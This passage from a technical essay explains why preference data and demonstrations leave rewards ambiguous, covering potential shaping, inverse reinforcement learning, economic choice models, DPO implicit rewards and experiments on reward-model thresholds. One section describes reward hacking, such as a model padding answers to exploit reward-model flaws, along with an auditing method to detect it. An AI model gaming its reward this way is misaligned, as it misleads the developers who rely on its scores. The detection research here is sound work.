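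$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ in the second cancels against the third, and so on, leaving $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ after $n$ steps. If the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as the path goes on. If the path ends, the term is zero when the end state has zero potential. The remaining $-\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The cross term in the quadratic cost worked the same way in continuous time.

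Suppose an agent in state A can either finish for a reward of 0.6, or move to state B for a reward of 0 and then finish for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose also that B has a potential of 10, while A and the end state have a potential of 0.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to the end | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| B to the end | 1 | 1 − 10 = −9 |

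The route through B is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ under the true reward and $9 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0.9$ under the shaped reward. Both rewards make B the better route by 0.3, so an observer who sees someone go through B cannot tell whether that person likes finishing by that route or loves arriving at B and hates leaving it.

The cancellation works only for the discount factor used in the shaping. If the same person becomes less patient and the discount factor falls to 0.5, finishing at once is better under the true reward, because it is worth 0.6 and the route through B is worth 0.5. But an analyst who had chosen the shaped rewards would calculate $9 - 0.5 \times 9 = 4.5$ for the route through B and predict that the person would take it.

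The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the potential shaping result to Porteus in 1975 and describe Ng, Harada and Russell as having re-established it. Their 1999 paper also added a partial converse, which says that apart from multiplication by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change to a reward that preserves the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. A programmer who makes any other change without knowing anything about the environment risks ending up with a worse policy.

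### What a perfect demonstrator leaves open

An observer who does know the environment must consider many more alternative rewards. In the example, the reward for finishing at once could be 0.3 or −100 instead of 0.6, and the route through B would still be the best. No potential can produce either change, because both widen the gap between the values of the two routes from A. Raising the potential of A by 2 lowers both values by 2 and leaves the gap at 0.3.

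Skalse and colleagues describe all such changes in their Theorem 3.2, which says that a perfect demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. Anyone can build a fitting reward by first choosing any value for each state. Each optimal action then gets the reward that, added to the discounted value of what follows, equals the current state's value. Every other action gets any reward that makes this sum smaller than the state's value. With values of 5 for A and 2 for B, for example, finishing from B gets a reward of 2, going from A to B gets $5 - 0.9 \times 2 = 3.2$, and finishing from A can get anything below 5.

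The theorem assumes a demonstrator who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. This assumption is stronger than Ng and Russell's, and it excludes the zero reward here. If all rewards were zero, finishing at once would be as good as going to B, so the demonstrator would sometimes finish at once. A real expert with two equally good options may always take the same one, and then the observer cannot tell a tie from a strict preference.

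All these rewards have the same best policies, so any of them will do for finding a best policy in the same environment. But they lead to different predictions about how often a distracted person will leave A by the wrong exit, because someone who loses 0.3 by the mistake will probably make it more often than someone who loses 100.9.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Real records contain such mistakes, or at least choices that look like them. A model with one best action for each situation cannot explain why people in the same observed situation choose differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this statistical degeneracy. If we take such a model literally, one person who finishes at once from A rules out every reward under which going to B is strictly better, even if a thousand others went to B.

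Later researchers therefore assumed that the demonstrator is noisy. According to Skalse and colleagues, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and Ziebart and co-authors (2008) both used a *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator, who takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,b\,Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\,b\,Q(s,a')}} .$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward from taking $a$ now and acting perfectly afterwards, and $b$ sets how strongly the choice favors actions with higher $Q$. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, where $Q$ replaces an answer's score.

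At A, $Q$ is 0.9 for going to B and 0.6 for finishing at once. A demonstrator with $b = 1$ goes to B 57% of the time, and one with $b = 10$ goes there 95% of the time. The zero reward no longer fits, because under it the demonstrator would go to B 50% of the time whatever $b$ is. A reward of −100 for finishing at once does not fit the demonstrator with $b = 1$ either, because under it that demonstrator would practically never finish at once. An observer who knows $b$ can divide the log-odds of the two choices (0.3 when $b = 1$) by $b$ to find how much better the route through B is.

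So a demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who makes none. This assumes that the frequency of a mistake follows this exact formula. If people make mistakes for reasons unrelated to what is at stake, the observer will still compute a gap, but it will be wrong.

Ziebart and co-authors (2010) used a different noisy demonstrator, one that maximises *causal entropy*. This agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable, and it takes future bonuses into account when it plans. The choice formula looks the same, but the value of a state is now $\frac{1}{b}\log\sum_a e^{bQ(s,a)}$ instead of the largest $Q$, so having several good options is worth more than having one.

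The difference can change the inferred reward. Suppose a demonstrator at A can move to B, which has one exit worth 1, or to C, which has two exits worth 1 each, and both moves have zero reward. With $b = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses B and C equally often. A causal-entropy demonstrator values C at $1 + \log 2$, or about 1.69, and goes there 65% of the time. If the recorded demonstrator chooses C 65% of the time, an analyst who assumes the first model will conclude that going to C is worth 0.62 more than going to B, while an analyst who assumes the second will find no difference in the rewards.

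The two models can lead to different rewards, but they leave the same amount undetermined. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 shows that, for a known $b$, either kind of noisy policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and *redistribution over next states*. Redistribution is possible only when the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as 1 and 1. The demonstrator has to act before knowing the outcome, and so behaves the same way under both.

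Even when potential shaping is the only ambiguity, many rewards fit the same policy. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function has 400 values. The policy supplies 300 numbers, three independent probabilities per state, and the potential supplies the other 100. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) compares noisy and perfect demonstrators. To list the rewards that fit a noisy demonstrator, one chooses a value for each state. For a perfect demonstrator, one also chooses how much worse the other actions are than the demonstrated one.

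Both theorems are about policies, which include what the demonstrator would do in every state, but recorded behaviour covers only the states that somebody visited. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identification result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general sets, including continuous ones. It finds that the reward remains ambiguous in the same two ways, through potential shaping and through arbitrary changes to the reward in states the demonstrator never visits.

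### The same result in economics

Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. John Rust's 1987 study of bus-engine replacement is the standard example. In each period, the owner of an ageing bus either replaces the engine or keeps it, and the analyst tries to infer the costs from these decisions.

Economists use the reward to predict how people would respond to policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. Gillingham and co-authors estimated what car owners there want and simulated the effects of lower taxes. Machine learning researchers more often use the reward to train a system that acts well. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps. Its developers fitted it to 110 million trips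 and reported route recommendations that were 16–24% better.

Economists also interpret the noise differently, because people in their models make no mistakes. Each option comes with a *shock*, a passing advantage or drawback that the person sees and the analyst does not, and the person always picks the best option with the shock included. Independent Gumbel shocks lead to the same choice formula as the labellers' Gumbel errors did. Rawat and Rust find this more natural than the entropy bonus, since they do not see why anyone would care how random their own policy is. But Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with matching units, the shock model and the causal-entropy model give the same choice probabilities for the same reward. An analyst therefore cannot use records of states and actions to distinguish the models, even though one treats the variation as part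 of what people want and the other does not.

The equivalence makes it possible to see what remains free in both fields at once. Set $b = 1$ and let $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ be the expected value of the next state. The model consists of three equations:

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)} .$$

Taking the logarithm of the last equation gives $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$. Putting this into the second equation and solving for the reward gives

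$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] .$$

The observer knows $\pi$, $\gamma$ and the transition probabilities, but not $V$. Replace $V$ with any bounded function $f$ of the state, and let the same formula define a reward. Then $Q(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + f(s)$ solves the equations, because

$$\log\sum_a e^{\log\pi(a\mid s) + f(s)} = f(s) + \log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = f(s).$$

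*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the full set of rewards compatible with a demonstrated policy $\pi$. For any function $f$ of the state, there is a reward under which the value of each state is $f(s)$ and the choice probabilities are $\pi$, and every compatible reward corresponds to some $f$ in this way. The difference between any two of these rewards is potential shaping, where the potential is the difference between their $f$ functions with its sign reversed.

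More data cannot distinguish these rewards, because $f(s)$ adds the same amount to the $Q$ of every action in a state and cancels out of the choice probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that the likelihood is therefore flat across these rewards, so maximising it cannot single one out.

In the example with A and B, the true reward corresponds to $f(A) = 1.45$ and $f(B) = 1$. Setting $f$ to zero everywhere gives a reward of −0.55 for going from A to B, −0.85 for finishing from A, and 0 for finishing from B. Each of these values is the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes that action. Like the cost $(u+Kx)^2$ for Kalman's controllers, this reward only describes what the demonstrator does, and one can be built the same way for any noisy policy, whatever the demonstrator's goals.

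With $f = 0$, the discount factor also drops out of the formula, so the same reward fits for every $\gamma$. Someone who plans years ahead can therefore behave identically to someone who considers only the present step. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) attributes this point to Manski, who showed in 1993 that for any dynamic model of this kind, there is a static model that fits the same choices.

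Rust stated in 1994 that these models are in general not identifiable. Magnac and Thesmar used a two-period model to work out exactly how much is missing. Once the analyst has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and how much people like one reference option now and in the future, the choices determine all the remaining utilities. Every way of fixing them gives utilities that fit the data equally well. Economists often take the payoff of one action in each state as given, for instance by setting it to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that knowledge of the subject may suggest which action to use.

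An analyst who has fixed the discount factor and the shocks can use observed choices to compare two courses of action, even without knowing the future value of the reference option. For the bus owner, with replacement as the reference option, one course is to keep the engine now and replace it next period, and the other is to replace it in both periods, with the best possible decisions after that in either case. The analyst can recover the difference in total value between these courses, but not how much of it arises now and how much later. For the same reason, observed choices cannot rule out the shaped reward of 9 on arriving at B and −9 on leaving.

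Magnac and Thesmar also assume that people's expectations match the real probabilities of what happens next, which they call "quite a strong assumption". If the bus owner believes that engines fail more often than they do, an analyst who uses the true failure rate will mistake the owner's pessimism for a dislike of old engines. The analyst can't detect this mistake from the formula above, because it yields a reward that fits for any noisy policy.

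*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces a line from Daniel McFadden's 1970s model of one-off choices, through Rust and Ziebart, to direct preference optimisation. Most of the ambiguity in the dynamic models comes from the next state, because the observer cannot tell a reward for taking an action from a reward for reaching the state that follows. Standard language-model training has no next state, so the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]$ disappears from the formula, leaving only $f(x)$, one number for each prompt $x$, undetermined.

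## The view that the remaining ambiguity is harmless

A developer who trains a language model on comparisons needs a good model, not the labellers' true reward function. If every reward function that fits the comparisons leads to the same trained model, the developer can use any of them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues take this position in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), where they describe their goal as "recovering an arbitrary reward function from the optimal class". Whether they are right depends on which ambiguities the comparisons leave and which of those affect training.

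### What comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues answer the first part in a general setting, where a labeller compares *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions) by their total discounted reward. A response to a prompt is a very short trajectory that starts at the prompt.

Their Theorem 3.8 is about a labeller who compares pieces of trajectories of any length and makes Bradley–Terry errors with a known choice sharpness $b$. Unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can happen, because one of the two pieces may be empty and an empty piece has a total reward of zero. For example, if $b = 1$ and the labeller prefers a step to the empty piece 73% of the time, the reward for that step is about 1.

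In Theorem 3.9 the labeller compares only complete trajectories from the possible starting states. This leaves two ambiguities. Unreachable steps may have any reward, and potential shaping is possible as long as all starting states have the same potential. If that potential is 5, every trajectory's total reward falls by 5, so no comparison changes.

The next two theorems assume a labeller who never makes a mistake. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number then doesn't change the labeller's choices, so the scale is lost as well. When the labeller compares pieces of trajectories, a reward that fits the choices must at least put the possible single steps in the right order and agree with the true reward on which of them are worth zero (Theorem 3.10). In some environments every such reward fits, and in others only multiples of the true one do. When the labeller compares complete trajectories,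 the scale and the two ambiguities of Theorem 3.9 remain, and there may be others (Theorem 3.11). When the labeller chooses between lotteries, such as a coin toss between two trajectories, exactly those three ambiguities remain (Theorem 3.12).

Labellers who make mistakes therefore reveal more than perfect ones, just as noisy demonstrators do. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 produce the same ranking as rewards of 10, 1 and 0, but different error rates. A labeller with $b = 1$ prefers the first outcome to the second 73% of the time under the first set of rewards, and more than 99.9% of the time under the second. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring rewards this way relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on the labeller seeing each pair many times. It also assumes that people's error rates depend on the size of the gap between rewards, which needs separate evidence.

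Language-model data differ from the data in Theorem 3.9 because the prompts are the starting states and labellers compare only answers to the same prompt. No comparison connects two prompts, so their potentials no longer have to be equal. An analyst can therefore add a different constant $c(x)$ to the rewards of all answers to each prompt $x$ without changing how well the reward fits the comparisons. This is potential shaping for a one-step problem. The episode ends after the answer and the end state has zero potential, so the usual addition $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ becomes $-\Phi(x)$.

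These prompt constants are the only freedom left if $b$ is known and the comparisons connect all the answers to a prompt. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never across the pairs, an analyst can raise the rewards of C and D by the same amount without changing the fit. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar training comparisons. Real datasets cover few of the possible answers to any prompt, so the reward model has to generalise from other prompts to fill the gaps. The case for harmlessness assumes ideal data without these gaps.

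### From the reward to the trained model

The second part of the argument concerns the formula for the trained model, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. To derive it, fix a prompt and write the training objective as an average over the answers that the model $\pi$ gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Define

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} .$$

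Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of the second equation and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

When we put this into the objective, the reference model cancels and what remains is

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

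Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, which the reference model gives equally often. Their rewards are 1.386 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is 16 for A and 1 for B, so the best policy gives A with probability 16/17, or about 94%. The objective is 1.07 for this policy and 0.69 for the reference model. It is 1.04 for a model that always answers A, which has a higher expected reward than the best policy but also a larger penalty.

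Adding 3 to both rewards multiplies both exponentials and $Z(x)$ by $e^6$, so the factor cancels and the best policy still gives A 94% of the time. The same happens for any constant and any number of answers. Rewards that differ only by prompt constants therefore predict the same comparisons and lead to the same trained model. If two rewards differ in any other way, they lead to different trained models at the same $\beta$. So, given $b$, ideal comparisons contain exactly the information that training uses.

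Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for problems with many steps. They find that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy, provided the environment stays the same. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because a ranking does not determine choices between uncertain outcomes.

A prompt constant can still make training harder. Reinforcement learning samples some answers and adjusts the probability of each according to its reward. If all the rewards are close to 100, each update strongly favors whichever answers were sampled, and these effects cancel only over many samples. Rafailov and colleagues explain that earlier developers reduced this noise by subtracting a baseline, such as the score of a human-written answer, which makes training more stable without changing the best policy.

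The argument extends to rewards for parts of an answer. *From r to Q** (2024) treats each *token*, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action. Rewards that predict the same preferences then differ by potential shaping in the ordinary sense. In an answer of two tokens, a reward of 0 for the first and 1 for the second can become 5 and −4 if the state between them has a potential of 5. Comparisons of complete answers cannot show which token earned the reward, but the best policy is the same for both versions.

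### Scale does not cancel

Ambiguity in the choice sharpness is harder to dismiss as harmless. Suppose 80% of labellers choose A over B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with sharpness $b$, $b$ times the reward gap must equal the log-odds, $\ln 4 = 1.386$. The gap is therefore 1.386 if $b = 1$ and 0.693 if $b = 2$, and both fit the 80% figure exactly. But with $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 94% of the time under the first gap and 80% under the second.

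Combining the two formulas shows what matters:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})}\right)^{1/(b\beta)} .$$

The labellers' odds here are 4. The exponent is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the trained model's odds are 16 and 4.

Obermayer and Muckler set Kalman's effort weight $R$ to 1, which was harmless for any one operator because both weights came from the same behaviour and only their ratio mattered. In language-model training, the reward comes from the labellers, but the developer chooses the penalty separately, so setting $b$ to 1 determines how much penalty a given amount of agreement among labellers can offset.

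A defender of the harmless view can reply that the developer makes that decision anyway when choosing $\beta$. Someone who wrongly assumes $b = 1$ and uses $\beta = 0.5$ gets the same model as someone who knows that $b = 2$ and uses $\beta = 0.25$. A developer can also try several values of $\beta$ and keep the one with the best results, much as Apollo's engineers chose their weights. This corrects for $b$ even if the developer doesn't know its value.

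This is a good reply if $b$ is the same everywhere. But suppose labellers judge arithmetic carefully, with $b = 2$, and poems hastily, with $b = 1$. An 80% majority then corresponds to a reward gap of 0.693 in arithmetic and 1.386 in poetry. Standard training infers the same gap from both majorities, and no single $\beta$ corrects both.

Data from several experts can reduce this ambiguity. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies experts who differ in sharpness, and proves that the data determine only the product of each expert's sharpness and the reward gap. If two experts label the same pair and one prefers A 80% of the time and the other 94%, the second is twice as sharp, because the log-odds are twice as large. But sharpness values of 1 and 2 fit the data as well as values of 2 and 4 with all the rewards halved, so the overall scale is still undetermined.

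*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) allows the noise to differ from answer to answer. Each answer has an average reward and a standard deviation, and multiplying all of them by the same number leaves every preference unchanged. To remove this ambiguity, the paper proposes also collecting data on how often each answer's reward exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, called *anchors*. If an answer exceeds 0 in 84% of judgements and 1 in 50%, and the noise follows a normal distribution, its average and standard deviation must both be 1. The anchors fix the zero point as well as the scale, so they also remove the prompt constants. But they require absolute judgements, which comparisons alone cannot supply.

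### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the harmless view into practice. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula that expresses the reward through the trained model, $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is impossible to compute in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities the developer can compute:

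$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

The developer adjusts the language model $\pi$ directly to minimise this loss over the labelled pairs. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the model's *implicit reward*. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so every answer has an implicit reward of 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Training then tends to raise the chosen answer's implicit reward relative to the rejected one's.

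In the example with an even reference and $\beta = 0.5$, the model that gives A 94% of the time has an implicit reward of 0.316 for A and −1.070 for B. Each is lower than the original reward, 1.386 for A and 0 for B, by 1.070, which is $\beta\log Z(x)$. The gap between A and B is still 1.386, as the labellers' 80% majority requires.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $c(x)$. They prove that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that has the form of an implicit reward, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. There can't be two, because if equivalent rewards both had this form, for models $\pi$ and $\pi'$, then $\pi'$ would equal $\pi$ times $e^{c(x)/\beta}$. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so that factor must be 1 and $c(x)$ must be 0. Economists remove the same freedom by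 setting the payoff of one action to zero, while DPO requires that $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ add up to 1 over all answers.

The same algebra also shows that any language model $\pi$ that can give the same answers as the reference model is optimal for some reward. If the reward in training is $\pi$'s own implicit reward, $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, then the best policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, equals $\pi$. A model that names Jacob Zuma as the current South African president 99% of the time and one that names him 1% of the time are therefore both optimal, each for its own implicit reward.

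Control theorists had already encountered this. Kreindler and Jameson showed that every control law of Kalman's kind is optimal if the cost may include a cross term. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves a version for discrete-time systems, in which any stabilising linear feedback is optimal for some quadratic cost that is positive whenever the state or the control is nonzero.

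Kalman avoided the problem by ruling out cross terms. Standard preference training places no comparable restriction on the reward, so an implicit reward is evidence about the labellers only to the extent that it fits their comparisons. A developer who trains with DPO has that evidence, but computing the implicit reward of an arbitrary model only restates the model's probabilities.

The implicit reward also has practical limits. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that it is undefined for answers that the reference model gives zero probability, and unreliable where that probability is very small.

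The equivalence between DPO and ordinary reward modelling also holds only at the ideal solution. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same language models, with the same data and loss. The implicit ones were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, though they did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. The analysis traces the gap to how training changes the scores. Because the implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens, raising it for one answer can leave the reward of a reworded version unchanged, or even lower it. The language models dated from 2024 or earlier, but their age does not affect the underlying point that two methods can agree on what the comparisons determine and still disagree about answers that nobody compared.

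### Reading a reward off a trained model

Several researchers have used the formula in reverse to infer a reward from a model that somebody else trained. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *IR3* to find *reward hacking*, where a model exploits flaws in its reward model, for instance by padding its answers because longer ones score higher. They imagine an auditor who can sample answers from the model before and after preference training but cannot access the reward model.

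For each prompt, the auditor mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the earlier one, then trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. The ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus any constant for the prompt. By the formula for the trained model, this score equals $r/\beta$ up to such a constant. For the 94% model in the example, the gap between A's and B's scores is 2.77, which is 1.386 divided by 0.5. An auditor who doesn't know $\beta$ cannot recover the original scale of $r$.

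Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards could explain the same model, but say they don't need the original reward, only one that faithfully explains how training changed the behaviour. Their reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones in every configuration. They then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards and compared these models' answers with those of the original trained models. Win rates were within two percentage points of 50%. This second test suits the harmless view better because it checks the trained model directly, whereas a correlation across prompts also depends on the prompt constants, which the auditor's training task does not determine.

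Beigi and colleagues break each score down into contributions from features inside the scoring network, and flag features that contribute unusually much to known examples of hacking. The flagged features identified hacked answers with more than 90% precision. In principle, though, the contribution of a feature shared by all answers to a prompt, such as the prompt's topic, can change without affecting the auditor's task. An auditor can therefore trust a finding that padding raises one answer's score over another's more than a finding that the model earns high rewards on medical questions.

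*Learning from Failures* (2025) treats non-uniqueness as a defect. It argues that earlier attempts to infer rewards from trained language models inherit the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning because they weight all preference pairs equally. Its method concentrates on the pairs where the inferred reward fails, which can produce a sharper reward from limited data. But if each pair compares answers to the same prompt, no choice of pairs can determine the constant added to the reward for each prompt.

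### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Developers use reward models for more than training, and the prompt constants and the scale affect each use differently. Liu and colleagues advise either fixing a normalisation or interpreting the scores only through the comparisons and rankings they imply. The table shows which uses this advice matters for.

| Use of the reward model | Effect of a different constant for each prompt | Effect of a different overall scale |
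|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt | None | None |
| Training with a penalty for leaving the reference model | None | Changes the model, unless $\beta$ changes too |
| Selecting the best answers from many prompts together | Can change the selection | None |
| Accepting every answer above a fixed score | Can change which answers pass | Can change which answers pass |
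| Comparing average scores from different sets of prompts | Can reverse the order | Changes the size of the difference |
| Adding the scores of two reward models | None when choosing among answers to one prompt | Can reverse the choice if only one model's scale changes |

Suppose a company shows users only answers that score above 0. One prompt has answers that score 1 and −1, and another has answers that score 4 and 2. The company rejects one answer to the first prompt and none to the second. Subtracting 3 from the second prompt's scores would give both prompts the same scores, and no comparison between answers to the same prompt could show which version is right.

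Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested such uses by setting a threshold for each of six open reward models so that it accepted 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The same thresholds accepted 26 to 35% of the answers in the other half. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, five of the six accepted between 46 and 60%. A threshold that works on familiar prompts can therefore become much more lenient when the prompts change.

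Averages have a similar weakness. The prompt constants cancel when a developer compares two models' averages on the same prompts, but not when the prompts differ. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts by length. All 17 of the reward models they tested gave lower average scores to answers in the longer half, although human ratings showed no clear difference. They also ranked five language models by average score in 20 trials, giving the models different mixes of prompts. The ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the trials, depending on the reward model. A company that tracks the average reward of its chatbot's answers each month could see it fall merely because users had begun to write longer questions.

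The main experiment in *Poolwise* concerns a common way of choosing training data, which is to score a large pool of answers to many prompts and keep the best. The pool contained four answers to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% that each reward model scored highest. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, so it could not affect best-of-N sampling or accuracy on comparisons, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers.

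Subtracting the arbitrary constants made the selection worse for all six reward models, although one might expect it to help. Average ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The original selections had averaged 3.20 to 3.33, and a random selection would have averaged 2.83. Two Claude models that acted as judges also made worse selections after the subtraction.

The constants therefore carried useful information about which prompts had good answers. Three of the six reward models were trained on ratings, which determine a level for each prompt. The other three were trained on comparisons, which leave that level undetermined, yet they lost more from the subtraction, between 0.15 and 0.33 points. Their constants must have gotten this information from something other than the comparison loss, and that loss does not guarantee that they would carry it on other data.

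Training can supply the missing information directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on the differences between ratings within each prompt, some with an added target for the prompt's average rating and some without. At the larger of two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the target ranked answers within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). But the model with the target selected answers from the pool that people had rated 0.12 points higher. A developer who chose between the two models by their accuracy on comparisons would therefore pick the worse one for selecting answers from the pool.

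The effect on the final language model is less clear. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data selected with and without the subtraction, and detected no difference between them. But the judges were so inconsistent when the order of the answers changed that the test could not show the models were equally good.

Adding two reward models together fails for a different reason. Suppose one model scores helpfulness and another scores safety. On helpfulness, 73% of labellers prefer A to B, which implies a reward gap of 1 if their consistency is $b = 1$. On safety, 69% prefer B to A, which implies a gap of 0.8 at the same $b$. With equal weights, A scores 0.2 higher overall. Prompt constants cannot change this, because they add the same amount to both answers. But if the safety labellers were less consistent, with $b = 0.5$, the same 69% would imply a gap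 of 1.6, and B would score 0.6 higher. Separate comparisons on helpfulness and safety fit both possibilities equally well, so the developer's weights have to set the relative scale of the two rewards, which the labels do not determine.

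## The view that more varied data can remove the ambiguity

A more optimistic view is that the ambiguity comes from the data and that better-designed observations can remove it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes. *Representational* ambiguity is only about how a reward is written down. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two lists differ only in their zero point and scale. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when rewards lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. They consider the first superficial and argue that an observer can remove the second by choosing what to observe.

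### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually add an assumption instead of new data. They fix the reward of one action, called the *anchor*, in every state. Kang restates Magnac and Thesmar's proof that the choices then determine all the other rewards, and a small version of the bus-engine problem shows how.

Suppose an engine is either good or worn. The next period starts with a good engine if the owner replaces it and a worn one if the owner keeps it. The owner replaces a good engine 20% of the time and a worn one 50% of the time. The discount factor is 0.9, the choice sharpness is 1, and the analyst sets the reward for replacing to zero in both states.

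The log-odds of the choices show how much better keeping is than replacing, counting the future. The difference is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ for a good engine and 0 for a worn one. To separate present from future, the analyst needs the value of each state. Replacing earns nothing now and leads to a good engine, so the formula $Q(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s)$ becomes

$$V(s) = 0.9\,V(\text{good}) - \log \pi(\text{replace}\mid s).$$

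For a good engine this gives $V = 1.61/0.1 = 16.09$, and for a worn one $V = 15.18$. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the $Q$ of keeping gives a reward for keeping of 2.21 for a good engine and 0.82 for a worn one.

A false anchor does no harm if the error is the same in every state. If the true reward for replacing is −1 in both states, all the rewards fall by 1 and no choice changes. But suppose an old engine has resale value when it is in good condition and none when it is worn, so that the true reward for replacing is 0 in the good state and −2 in the worn state. The true rewards for keeping are then 4.01 and 0.62, and the true rewards predict exactly the same choices as the analyst's.

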